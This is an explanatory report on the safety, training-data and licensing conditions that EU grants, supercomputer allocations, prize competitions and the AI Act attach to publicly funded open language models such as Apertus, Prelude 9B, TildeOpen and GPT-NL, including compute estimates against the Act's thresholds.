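# Safety, data-provenance and legal conditions on publicly funded open AI models

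## What is a publicly funded open model, and where do its conditions come from?

A publicly funded open model is a language model that anyone can download and run, with public money, supercomputer time or staff covering a substantial part of its development. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built one called Apertus. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, released another, Prelude 9B, in December 2026, as the Dutch news site WATTBA reported in *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026). Governments fund such models partly to support languages that commercial developers serve badly, and partly because they worry about relying on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 US authorities cut foreign companies off from Anthropic's strongest model overnight. Jörg Bienert, a co-founder of the association that coordinates the German project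 Soofi, described this as a wake-up call, as Ermisch reported in *AI made in Germany* (2026).

Publicly funded open models are subject to conditions on which text may be used to train them, what their builders must disclose, what their licences may forbid and what testing comes before release. The law sets some of these conditions, funders set others, and the builders set the rest themselves.

### How developers build a model and what they can release

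A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. In *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), the Dutch applied research organisation TNO defines a token as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers measure training text in tokens, now usually in trillions. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Prelude 9B has about nine billion parameters.

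Most of the text comes from the web. Instead of crawling the web themselves, many teams start from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages and gives the copies to anyone, or from cleaned-up datasets derived from it. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl skips pages behind a paywall and pages whose owners have opted out digitally, for instance through robots.txt, a short file listing the pages that a website's owner asks crawlers not to collect. Crawlers can ignore the file, and it does not affect copies made before the owner wrote it, which stay in circulation.

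The next step is to filter the raw web text, which contains a lot of spam, repetition and private information. The Latvian company Tilde has described its filters in unusual detail. For TildeOpen, a model covering 34 European languages, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, first dropped whole websites: those on blacklists, those with pornographic keywords in the address, and those with more than four subdomains, which are typically spam. They removed repeated lines and near-duplicate passages, then used simple counts to remove poor documents, such as those with fewer than 50 words or more than 11% digits. They also replaced e-mail addresses, phone numbers and bank account numbers with invented ones. Because they found propaganda in the Russian text, they sorted that text into 200 topic clusters and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or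 LGBT matters. Outsiders can judge this crude filter, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents, only because the team described it.

Pretraining is the expensive part. The model predicts each next token in the filtered text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. TildeOpen needed 2 trillion tokens and about 1.5 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Teams often keep their best text for a late phase called annealing. The German model Soofi S was trained on roughly 20 trillion tokens of mixed text and then 6.6 trillion of higher quality, according to its model card. A brief last phase increased the amount of text the model can handle at once. During pretraining, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights.

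The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies but does not hold a conversation or refuse requests. Prelude is a base model, and OpenEuroLLM's release announcement, *Prelude 9B*, warns against deploying it as a chatbot without further tuning and safety work. To make an assistant, developers continue training on examples of instructions with good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers. Models mostly learn to refuse requests at this stage. But Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers make critical safety decisions earlier, when they choose the data.

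Each stage produces something that a team can publish or withhold. After collection and filtering, the team can publish the text or, where copyright prevents that, a list of sources and the code to rebuild the dataset. Pretraining produces final weights, checkpoints, settings and logs. Tuning produces a second set of weights, and the team can also publish the instruction data used to train them. The OSAI Index, which rates models on openness, also covers documentation in the form of a scientific paper, a model card (a standard description of the model and its evaluation) and a datasheet (an equivalent description of the data).

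### Open-weight and fully open

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and the code and settings used to produce it. Someone who has only the weights can test how the model behaves but cannot look up whether a certain newspaper or medical forum was in the training data, so most conditions on data are very hard to check from the weights alone.

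Tan and colleagues point out that what most people call open source AI is really open-weight AI, and that some of it comes with restrictive licences that the company can revoke, as with Meta's Llama. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. In the same publication, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, credits the Swiss consortium with releasing weights, data and training code.

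The words "all or most" are open to interpretation. Soofi counts about 99% of its training mixture as publicly obtainable. The rest is a commercial archive of 193 million German press articles, which the consortium describes with statistics but does not share. OpenEuroLLM says it released training data with Prelude, but in early December 2026 it was still preparing the annealing-phase data.

Licences are a separate matter from data. Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company and partner in Apertus, announced the model under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use. CSCS (2026), the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, confirmed that the same licence covers the July 2026 update, Apertus 1.5. The larger Apertus has 70 billion parameters, so running it takes substantial hardware. People without their own servers can use a hosted version, which Public AI's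 *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) presents alongside the download.

### How public money reaches a model

Grants are the most visible route for public funding. The EU's Digital Europe Programme co-funds OpenEuroLLM. Germany's economics ministry put about €20 million into Soofi, according to Ermisch. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency gave €13.5 million to the Dutch model GPT-NL on behalf of the country's economics ministry, according to TNO's *GPT‑NL*.

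Supercomputer time can matter as much as cash. CSCS put more than 10 million GPU-hours on its Alps machine into Apertus and related research. *Apertus*, the launch announcement from EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, lists this contribution first among the funding. Prelude ran on 1,024 processors of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy, and TildeOpen on LUMI, another public machine. Tan and colleagues give earlier cases, among them BLOOM, which the BigScience initiative trained on the French machine Jean Zay, and several national models, such as GPT-SW3 and Poro, that relied mainly on European and national computing grants. They also say that spreading the hours over so many projects left none with enough to build a frontier model. Soofi instead trained on a commercial cloud that Deutsche Telekom runs in Munich.

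Public bodies also contribute people. Researchers, engineers and students at EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS built Apertus. GPT-NL is the work of about 25 people at TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research.

Procurement, where a public body pays as a customer, is harder to find. The nearest case is again Dutch. GPT-NL's first five pilot projects began in late February 2026, and Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that the interior ministry financed three of them. The other two customers were TNO and the Forensic Institute, which had built the model, so the pilots were not much like a government choosing among competing suppliers. The Dutch government planned to start with public services and extend the model to commercial use later, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026).

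The table sets out six of these releases. The size of GPT-NL comes from a March 2026 presentation by GPT-NL (2026).

| Model | Public backing | Parameters | Release | What outsiders can get | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | CSCS computing time, ETH Board | 8 and 70 billion | 2 September 2025 | Weights, checkpoints, training code, documented data; Apache 2.0 | EPFL; Swisscom |
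| Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | Same institutions, Alps supercomputer | 8 and 70 billion | 24 July 2026 | Fully open update with image and audio input; Apache 2.0 | CSCS; Public AI |
| Prelude 9B (EU) | Digital Europe Programme, Leonardo supercomputer | 9 billion | December 2026 | Base model, checkpoints, code, logs, data except the annealing phase; Apache 2.0 | OpenEuroLLM; WATTBA |
| TildeOpen (Latvia) | EU support, LUMI supercomputer | 30 billion | 2025 | Weights | Bergmanis and colleagues; Ermisch |
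| Soofi S (Germany) | Economics ministry, about €20 million | 31.6 billion | General release still in preparation in September 2026 | Preview for selected partners; permissive licence promised | Soofi; Ermisch |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | Economics ministry, €13.5 million | 26 billion | Pilots from February 2026 | Source code and the public part of the data; weights on request | TNO; GPT-NL; Computer Weekly |

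Two of the six do not yet meet the definition of an open-weight model. GPT-NL's builders decide who receives the weights. Soofi S is in closed beta, and its developers call it "not an open release" in the model card, although Ermisch describes the weights as publicly accessible. The card is more reliable here because it comes from the people who control access. Both models are still relevant because their builders accepted many of the same conditions on data.

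Four other model families are regular points of comparison. EuroLLM comes from an EU-funded consortium of universities and companies, and Bergmanis and colleagues compared TildeOpen with a 22-billion-parameter preview version of EuroLLM. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center developed Salamandra, and Teuken came from the German research project OpenGPT-X. OLMo is made by the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, a nonprofit with a philanthropic founder, so it only marginally counts as publicly funded, but it is a standard reference for full openness. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the Soofi team ranks its model against OLMo's 32-billion-parameter version and Apertus as the fully open competition.

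### Law, funder or project

GPT-NL is a convenient illustration, because all three sources of conditions have left their mark on it.

Legal conditions apply to public and private developers alike. Article 53(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That includes respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which permits text and data mining unless the rights holder has objected. Objections for online content must be machine-readable but need not be in robots.txt. Van Oort and colleagues know of no crawling tool that recognises every possible form of objection with an acceptable error rate. They avoided the problem in their own targeted crawls by collecting only from sites whose owners had explicitly agreed, and they reason that this consent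 immediately satisfies Article 53(1)(c).

A funder's terms bind only those who take the money. According to UKB (2026), the consortium of Dutch research libraries, the Dutch subsidy came with a brief to offer the model to companies and to give it free of charge to non-commercial users such as university researchers. Computer Weekly reports that the subsidy conditions also require the project to recover its running costs, and that the price of access reflects this. Companies will presumably cover those costs. In this case public funding gave the builders a reason to charge, so it does not always promote openness. The project also has its own reason for the controlled licence, since TNO wants to know who uses the model so that it can tell them about changes, for example after a data owner opts out.

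Developers set some conditions themselves. For the public part of GPT-NL's training text, van Oort and colleagues admitted only public-domain works and text under two Creative Commons licences, CC0 and CC-BY, which allow commercial reuse and require at most credit to the author. (Program code had its own short list of permissive licences.) No statute required this. They chose to be cautious wherever the law was uncertain, and because legislation and case law have left unclear whether a model is a derivative work of its training text, they assumed that it might be. They therefore excluded Wikipedia, whose licence requires derivative works to carry the same terms. That requirement could have determined how they licensed the finished model. They instead turned facts from Wikidata, a CC0 database, into Dutch sentences.

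Projects do not always separate these sources in describing their work. EPFL's launch announcement for Apertus cites Swiss data protection law, Swiss copyright law and the transparency obligations of the AI Act, then describes filters that respect website opt-outs "even retroactively". Readers cannot tell whether the law requires the retroactive step or the team chose it. If the team chose it, they could drop it from the next version of Apertus, and other developers would not have to adopt it.

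## What do funders require in their calls, grants and supercomputer allocations?

The conditions on public funding are set out in the call for proposals, the grant agreement and, for supercomputer time, the terms of access. The EU's documents are detailed about who may receive support and how recipients must account for it, and its main grant call is fairly firm on openness. The EU documents are vague about safety testing and mostly refer to the law on training data.

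### The call behind OpenEuroLLM

The most detailed terms are in the European Commission's call document *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (February 2024), which covers four topics. One of them, DIGITAL-2024-AI-06-FINETUNE, offered up to €25 million to a consortium that would release an open-source foundation model. A foundation model is a large general model that others adapt to their own purposes through further training (fine-tuning). The Commission intended the model mainly for small and medium-sized European companies.

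OpenEuroLLM almost certainly got its grant under this topic. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, an EU project page, does not name the call but gives the EU's contribution as €20.65 million. The Commission had capped grants under the other three topics at €20 million, €5 million and €4 million, so only FINETUNE could have paid that much. The dates also fit, since the Commission planned to sign the agreement in February 2025 and, according to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the project was one year old in early March 2026.

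Under this topic, the EU pays half of a participant's eligible costs, or 75% for small and medium-sized companies. A grant of €20.65 million therefore implies total costs of between €27.5 million and €41.3 million, and the participants have to cover the rest.

In May 2024, eight days before the deadline, the European Commission amended two pages of the call document, one listing the deliverables and performance indicators for FINETUNE and the other containing the award criteria. According to the update notice in its *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning* (2024), the change was minor and did not affect the topic conditions, eligibility rules or evaluation criteria. The February text is therefore still a good guide to what applicants had to offer.

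Applicants propose their own plans for meeting a call's topic description, and outside experts score them. The Commission then prepares a grant agreement with the winner, whose milestones and deliverables go into Annex 1. The agreement makes these commitments enforceable, because the Commission can reduce the grant if the project breaches its obligations. OpenEuroLLM's detailed obligations therefore depend on its own Annex 1, and the call shows only what the Commission asked for.

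### Release and training data

The Commission asked for the model to be released under an open licence with "all relevant components" made available, such as anonymised training datasets, algorithms and model weights. The list of deliverables repeats these three items. This is close to requiring a fully open model, and it is the firmest of the conditions on the model itself.

The call still leaves the consortium a good deal of room. The European Commission named no licence, so the call left OpenEuroLLM free to choose Apache 2.0 or any other licence that counts as open for Prelude. The Commission also set no standard for anonymisation, which is a demanding requirement for trillions of tokens of web text, and did not say what a project should do with text that it may train on but may not republish.

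The FINETUNE topic does not mention copyright, website opt-outs or where the training text should come from. The ethics clause requires every project under the call to comply with applicable EU, international and national law, which includes copyright law, and mentions the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by name. The Commission was more explicit five months later, in a July 2024 sister call that funded collecting language data and fine-tuning existing models. In that document, also titled *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), it told applicants to gather data in compliance with the 2019 copyright directive and the GDPR, and added that the consortium might later work on a "copyright infrastructure" that takes account of rights holders' interests.

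A project must obey the law whether or not its grant call names the statute, but naming it makes the duty harder to overlook and may give the funder a contractual remedy on top of any action by a court or regulator. Neither call requires retroactive opt-out filtering, in which developers remove text from sites that objected only after the text was collected, as the Apertus team did with its web data. A European consortium that does this must be acting on a legal duty or its own decision.

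Some of OpenEuroLLM's work on data goes beyond the Commission's call. The project helped build MixtureVitae, a large training dataset of permissively licensed material, although the Commission had not asked for permissive sources. It has also started a documented catalogue of candidate training datasets, with read-only copies on several public supercomputers so that other teams don't need to store their own. The catalogue helps with the transparency the Commission wanted, but listing candidates is not the same as releasing the data used to train a particular model.

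### Is safety testing a condition of the grant?

People often say that public funders demand safety evaluation. For FINETUNE this is true only in a weak sense.

Two passages in the topic concern testing. In the project's scope, the European Commission wrote that "attention should be paid" to the model's performance, transparency and security, with suitable tests that comply with the then-forthcoming AI Act. The second passage is in the list of seven key performance indicators, which the Commission uses to track a project's progress. Three count the languages in which the model scores well on a standard benchmark, two record the amount of training data and computing, and one is a transparency index. The last is "validation of the safety of the deployable model, through appropriate testing procedures."

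The Commission did not say which harms the tests should cover, who should run them, what result would be good enough or whether the findings should be published. A consortium could meet the indicator with anything from an afternoon running a public benchmark to months of paid red-teaming. The meaning of "deployable" is also unclear. OpenEuroLLM warns users not to deploy Prelude as a chatbot without more tuning and safety work, so the consortium could reasonably argue that Prelude is not yet the model the indicator covers.

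The award criteria and their sub-criteria don't mention safety either. Evaluators give each proposal up to five points each for relevance, implementation and impact, and a proposal needs at least three on each and ten overall. They can consider safety indirectly, because they judge how well a proposal matches the topic's objectives and how likely it is to achieve the expected outcomes. But a proposal could lose a point for a weak testing plan and still win because of its languages, team and computing plan.

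The ethics review has more force because proposals must go through it before the Commission authorises funding. For AI projects, the reviewers check human oversight, fairness, transparency and responsible social impact. Technical experts separately assess robustness, which the Commission explains as the system's reliability "not to cause unintentional harm". The Commission can then write specific ethics requirements into the grant agreement, such as an opinion from an ethics committee. This is the most plausible way for a safety condition to become binding if the consortium did not volunteer it.

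This review is limited because it happens before the model exists, so the experts are judging a plan. Also, "unintentional harm" does not obviously include deliberate misuse by people who download the weights, which is one of the main worries about open models.

Safety testing under FINETUNE is therefore an objective with an indicator. It becomes a term of the grant if it enters the agreement through the consortium's own plan or the ethics review. The EU's project page describes OpenEuroLLM as ensuring compliance with the AI Act, but that promotional description does not show what the project has contracted to do.

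### Ownership and security

The call sets strict security conditions, but they concern companies and countries. Applicants must be established in an EU member state or another eligible country. A company controlled from elsewhere can take part only if it guarantees that its involvement will not endanger the essential security interests of the EU and its members. FINETUNE requires at least four independent applicants from three eligible countries, and all work, including subcontracted work, must take place in eligible countries. Unlike the safety indicator, these rules are pass-or-fail.

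They matter for OpenEuroLLM because AMD Silo AI, which co-leads the project, belongs to an American chip company. Its Finnish subsidiary is among the beneficiaries and presumably had to give such guarantees.

The security rules are harder to reconcile with the demand for an open licence. For security reasons, the European Commission wanted a European entity, free of outside control, to license the model and its components to "European actors meeting the necessary conditions". The grant rules also limit how participants transfer or license the results and require them to exploit the results first in eligible countries. OpenEuroLLM nevertheless released Prelude under Apache 2.0, which sets no such limits, so either the Commission accepts a loose reading of these clauses or it settled the matter with OpenEuroLLM in the grant agreement. The call does not explain how a model could be both open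 to everyone and licensed to European actors who meet conditions.

### Supercomputer time

The FINETUNE grant did not come with enough computing to train the model. On its funding portal, the European Commission stated that the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that allocates time on European supercomputers, would provide access. However, the call document states only that applicants should obtain computing from facilities such as EuroHPC's. By March 2026, OpenEuroLLM had secured what it called a substantial amount of time on four EuroHPC machines but still needed more. Its coordinator, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, named computing for the final models as a significant remaining challenge.

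The access terms suggest that EuroHPC does not use supercomputer time as leverage over how models are built or released, though the time is worth a great deal to such a project. EuroHPC JU (2024) set out the obligations for one of its main access routes, open to companies and public bodies that need computing for AI. The call details contain no term on the licence of a resulting model, the origin of its training data or safety testing. Recipients must submit a final report within three months of finishing, with their results and their comments on using the machines. They must also acknowledge EuroHPC in publications, using a prescribed sentence, and help with publicity material on request. EuroHPC may publish the report after a year.

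The only restriction on use is that applicants commit not to use the project's results for military purposes. The call details do not oblige them to pass this commitment on to others, so a team could keep it and still publish weights under a permissive licence, and a defence company could then download them.

The scoring criteria don't cover safety either. Two independent experts grade each proposal on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of its implementation, with the same thresholds the Commission uses for its grants. Proposals that pass receive computing time in order of arrival until none is left.

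EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), a newer route for scientific users, focuses on "ethical" AI, including large language models. The three assessment criteria are still excellence, innovation and impact, and implementation. The word "ethical" probably reflects the politics of the programme. The 2024 law that created a EuroHPC initiative for AI start-ups has "trustworthy artificial intelligence" in its title, as the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* records. EuroHPC JU says in its FAQ on AI Factories, the support centres built around these supercomputers, that users generally commit to acknowledging the resources, contributing to dissemination events and submitting a report. The computing time is free, and individual calls can add conditions.

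OpenEuroLLM has a separate, strategic allocation, so its terms may differ from these. National funders can set more specific terms. The Dutch subsidy for GPT-NL, for example, came with a brief on who should get the model for free and a requirement to recover running costs.

### Prizes for training large models

The EU has also awarded supercomputer time through competitions run by AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project. The Large AI Grand Challenge, launched in November 2023, attracted 94 proposals. Four companies won, and each received €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI or Leonardo. A fifth company, Multiverse Computing, later received funding and 800,000 hours on another machine. According to AI4Europe's *AI-BOOST > Large AI Grand Challenge*, only small and medium-sized companies established in the EU could apply, and their projects had to focus exclusively on civil applications.

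The winners had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, an article from the EU's research information service, says that after that year they "will have to" either release the model under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. LUMI's announcement gives the same two options but says only that the winners "are expected to" choose one. Only the contest rules could settle whether they must.

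Even on the stricter wording, this openness condition is weak, because a company could meet it by publishing a paper while keeping its model entirely private. The phrase "open-source licence for non-commercial use" is close to a contradiction, since the usual definition of open source does not allow a ban on commercial use. Tilde, one of the four winners, released its model's weights, although the prize conditions alone did not require it to. The model, TildeOpen, has 30 billion parameters, the minimum required, and training it took about three-quarters of the hours that each winner received.

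The second competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, was for a much larger model. According to *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission offered a single winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year to train a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters, and expected the challenge "to deliver open models". Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), the launch notice from the Italian supercomputing centre that hosts Leonardo, is firmer and requires the model to align fully with the AI Act and with open science principles, including open weights and architecture. *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology companies, also treats a commitment to open science, AI Act compliance and broad access as a condition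 of eligibility.

In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Its announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), promises an openly available model in all 24 official EU languages but specifies no licence, training-data commitment or testing requirement. The binding terms would be in the guide for applicants and in any agreement with the winner.

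If the summaries are accurate, the Frontier competition is stricter on weights than its predecessor, because publishing a paper no longer seems to be enough. It requires less on data than FINETUNE, since "open weights and architecture" does not include the training text. The AI Act condition adds little, because a company that offers such a model in the EU must follow the Act whether or not it wins a prize.

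The table compares the four sources of support. Its entries for the two competitions come from official announcements and summaries, which may not include every rule.

| Support | Licence and release | Training data | Safety testing | Reporting | Penalty for breach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINETUNE grant (2024) | Open licence, none named; weights and algorithms | Release of anonymised datasets; compliance with general law, including the GDPR | Performance indicator; no test or pass mark | Deliverables, cost reports, dissemination plan within six months | Reduced grant, repayment, possible exclusion from EU funding | European Commission |
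| EuroHPC access for AI and data-intensive applications (2024) | No term | No term | No term | Final report within three months | Possible bar on future proposals if the report is missing | EuroHPC JU |
| Large AI Grand Challenge (2023–2024) | Open-source licence for non-commercial use, or published findings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, apart from publication as an alternative to release | Not mentioned | CORDIS; LUMI; AI4Europe |
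| Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026) | Open weights and architecture | Not mentioned | AI Act alignment; no test named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Cineca; European DIGITAL SME Alliance |

### What happens when a project breaks the terms

For an ordinary EU grant, the main sanction is financial. The Commission normally pays about 80% of the maximum grant near the start, makes one or more interim payments against cost reports, and calculates the final amount when the project ends. According to the *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025), a commentary on the EU's standard contract, the Commission can refuse to reimburse spending that the rules do not allow (Article 27). It can also reduce the grant if a project has done the work improperly or breached an obligation, even if every invoice is in order (Article 28). Article 34 covers administrative sanctions.

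If the earlier payments exceed the final grant, the Commission asks the coordinator to repay the difference. For example, if OpenEuroLLM had received only an 80% advance on its €20.65 million grant, about €16.5 million, and the Commission then cut the grant by 30% to about €14.5 million, the coordinator would have to repay roughly €2.1 million. The grant agreement determines whether the other participants share liability for that debt. The Commission can also exclude organisations from future funding if they have shown significant deficiencies in meeting their main obligations under an earlier EU grant.

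If a team does not submit its final report, EuroHPC may disqualify future proposals from any member of the research group. For academics who cannot afford commercial computing, that could hurt more than a reduced grant. But the access terms apply this sanction to missing reports, so a team that trained on unlawfully copied text but submitted its report on time would not trigger it.

No EU funder is publicly known to have reduced or reclaimed support because an open language model broke a condition on data, licensing or safety. It is too early to read much into this, because the Commission settles the final amount only when a project ends. FINETUNE projects last 24 to 36 months, so OpenEuroLLM should end between early 2027 and early 2028. Even then, the vague wording will make a reduction difficult to justify on safety grounds. It is easy to establish that a dataset is missing if the agreement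 lists it as a deliverable, but much harder to show that a consortium's tests were not "appropriate" when nobody defined the word beforehand.

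## What does the EU AI Act require of these models, and how have projects complied?

EU funders mostly leave rules on training data to the law, and the AI Act is the most specific law on language models. It requires less of today's publicly funded open models than their launch announcements suggest. Developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the release is open enough, the Act exempts them from most of the other documentation requirements, and it doesn't require safety testing for models of their size.

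### Which models the Act covers

The relevant duties apply to general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (single calculations, abbreviated FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative, so the category may exclude a very narrow model above it or include a versatile one below it.

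There is a rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. OpenEuroLLM gives Prelude's size as 9.095 billion parameters and its training text as about 10 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

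6 × (9.095 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³

This is more than five times the indicative threshold. TildeOpen, which has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²³ floating-point operations to train. Both are therefore general-purpose models unless the Commission finds an unusual reason to treat them otherwise.

Companies that adapt these models rarely take on the same duties. The Commission considers a company that fine-tunes a model to be the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Prelude that would be about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

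Two exclusions in the Act may cover universities' work on models. Recital 25, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A team can thus train and test a model in the laboratory without complying with Article 53.

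Neither exclusion helps much once the weights are public. The Commission counts a download as placing a model on the market, and a permissive licence lets companies use the model commercially, which is hard to reconcile with a purely scientific purpose. OpenEuroLLM describes Prelude as a research foundation, but the call that almost certainly funded it was for a model that small companies could adapt. The Act's definition of making a model available requires a commercial activity, so a public university could still argue that giving away weights doesn't meet it. The Apertus team has not taken that position. It filled in the Commission's form and gives a date on which it placed Apertus 1.5 on the EU market.

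### Four duties and the open-source exemption

Article 53(1) sets out four duties for providers, the organisations that develop models and place them on the market under their own names. The European Commission's *Article 53* has the current wording.

Under point (a), a provider must keep technical documentation that covers the training and testing process and the evaluation results. The provider does not have to publish this, but must give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Point (b) requires the provider to give downstream developers, who build the model into their own products, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. In practice this includes the model's intended tasks, input and output formats and technical requirements, and the origin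 of its training data.

Point (c) requires a copyright policy that includes respect for opt-outs. Point (d) requires a public summary of the training content on the official template. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they release the model.

Article 53(2) exempts a model from points (a) and (b) if it has a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and if the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Article 54 exempts providers from appointing a representative under the same conditions. Providers must still have a copyright policy, produce the summary and meet the general duty to cooperate with the authorities.

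The exemption does not depend on releasing training data, so an open-weight model with secret data can qualify as easily as a fully open one. It probably saves a fully open project little work, because such a project publishes most of the technical information anyway, but it removes the legal obligation to do so. Apertus's developers could publish a much less detailed technical report with their next model without breaching Article 53(1)(a), because that provision would not apply to them.

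A provider can lose the exemption through its licence terms or by charging for the model, since the Commission limits the exemption to releases "without monetisation". Whether a licence that bans harmful uses still qualifies is a difficult question. GPT-NL seems to fall outside the exemption because it controls access and charges commercial users. If it is a general-purpose model, TNO and its partners would therefore need both sets of documentation. With 26 billion parameters, GPT-NL would pass the indicative threshold for general-purpose models after training on about 640 billion tokens.

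### When a model poses systemic risk

The exemption also does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which is risk that could affect the whole EU market or society. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

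Apertus is the publicly funded model to check. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

The Apertus team's own figure is 6.74 × 10²⁴. The rule leaves out some computation, such as comparing the tokens in a passage with one another, so a 7% gap is unsurprising. Both figures are about two-thirds of the threshold.

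| Model | Parameters | Text tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Prelude | 9.095 billion | about 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Apertus, larger version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Apertus 1.5, larger version | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 71% |

The last row leaves out image and audio data, which would raise the total. Article 51 counts cumulative computation, so a team that kept training the same 70-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

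Above the threshold, Article 55 adds four duties, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the consolidated Act. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack. The last duty makes limited sense for open weights, since anyone can download them, but it still matters before release.

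A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at that point that the model does not have the most advanced capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold.

The AI Act does not require safety testing for Apertus, Prelude or TildeOpen. Even for a closed model of the same size, Article 53(1)(a) would require only a record of the testing and its results, without prescribing which tests to run. The FINETUNE call refers to tests that comply with the Act, but the Act sets no testing standard for a model as small as Prelude.

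EUROPA, the consortium that won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, will probably cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A conventional model with 400 billion parameters would do so after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of what the first Apertus used. The estimate is less certain for a mixture-of-experts model, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token and only those count. If EUROPA crosses the threshold, its open licence won't exempt it from any of the obligations in Articles 53 to 55.

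### Dates, penalties and the 2026 amendment

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but the first Apertus came out on 2 September 2025, so it had no grace period. Its developers had little time to prepare, because the Commission published the summary template only on 24 July 2025.

The AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a small provider is therefore €15 million, which is more than the entire €13.5 million subsidy for GPT-NL. *GPAI Training Transparency* cites reporting by Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied with the summary requirement. It is published by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity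 College Dublin that tracks and grades the summaries.

Companies that build on a general-purpose AI model can also complain to the European Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission directs authors and publishers to mediation and the courts instead.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the two duties that bind open models are unchanged. Those duties are in Article 53, and the Commission's online edition of the Act, which marks amended passages, shows none there. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new bans and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes.

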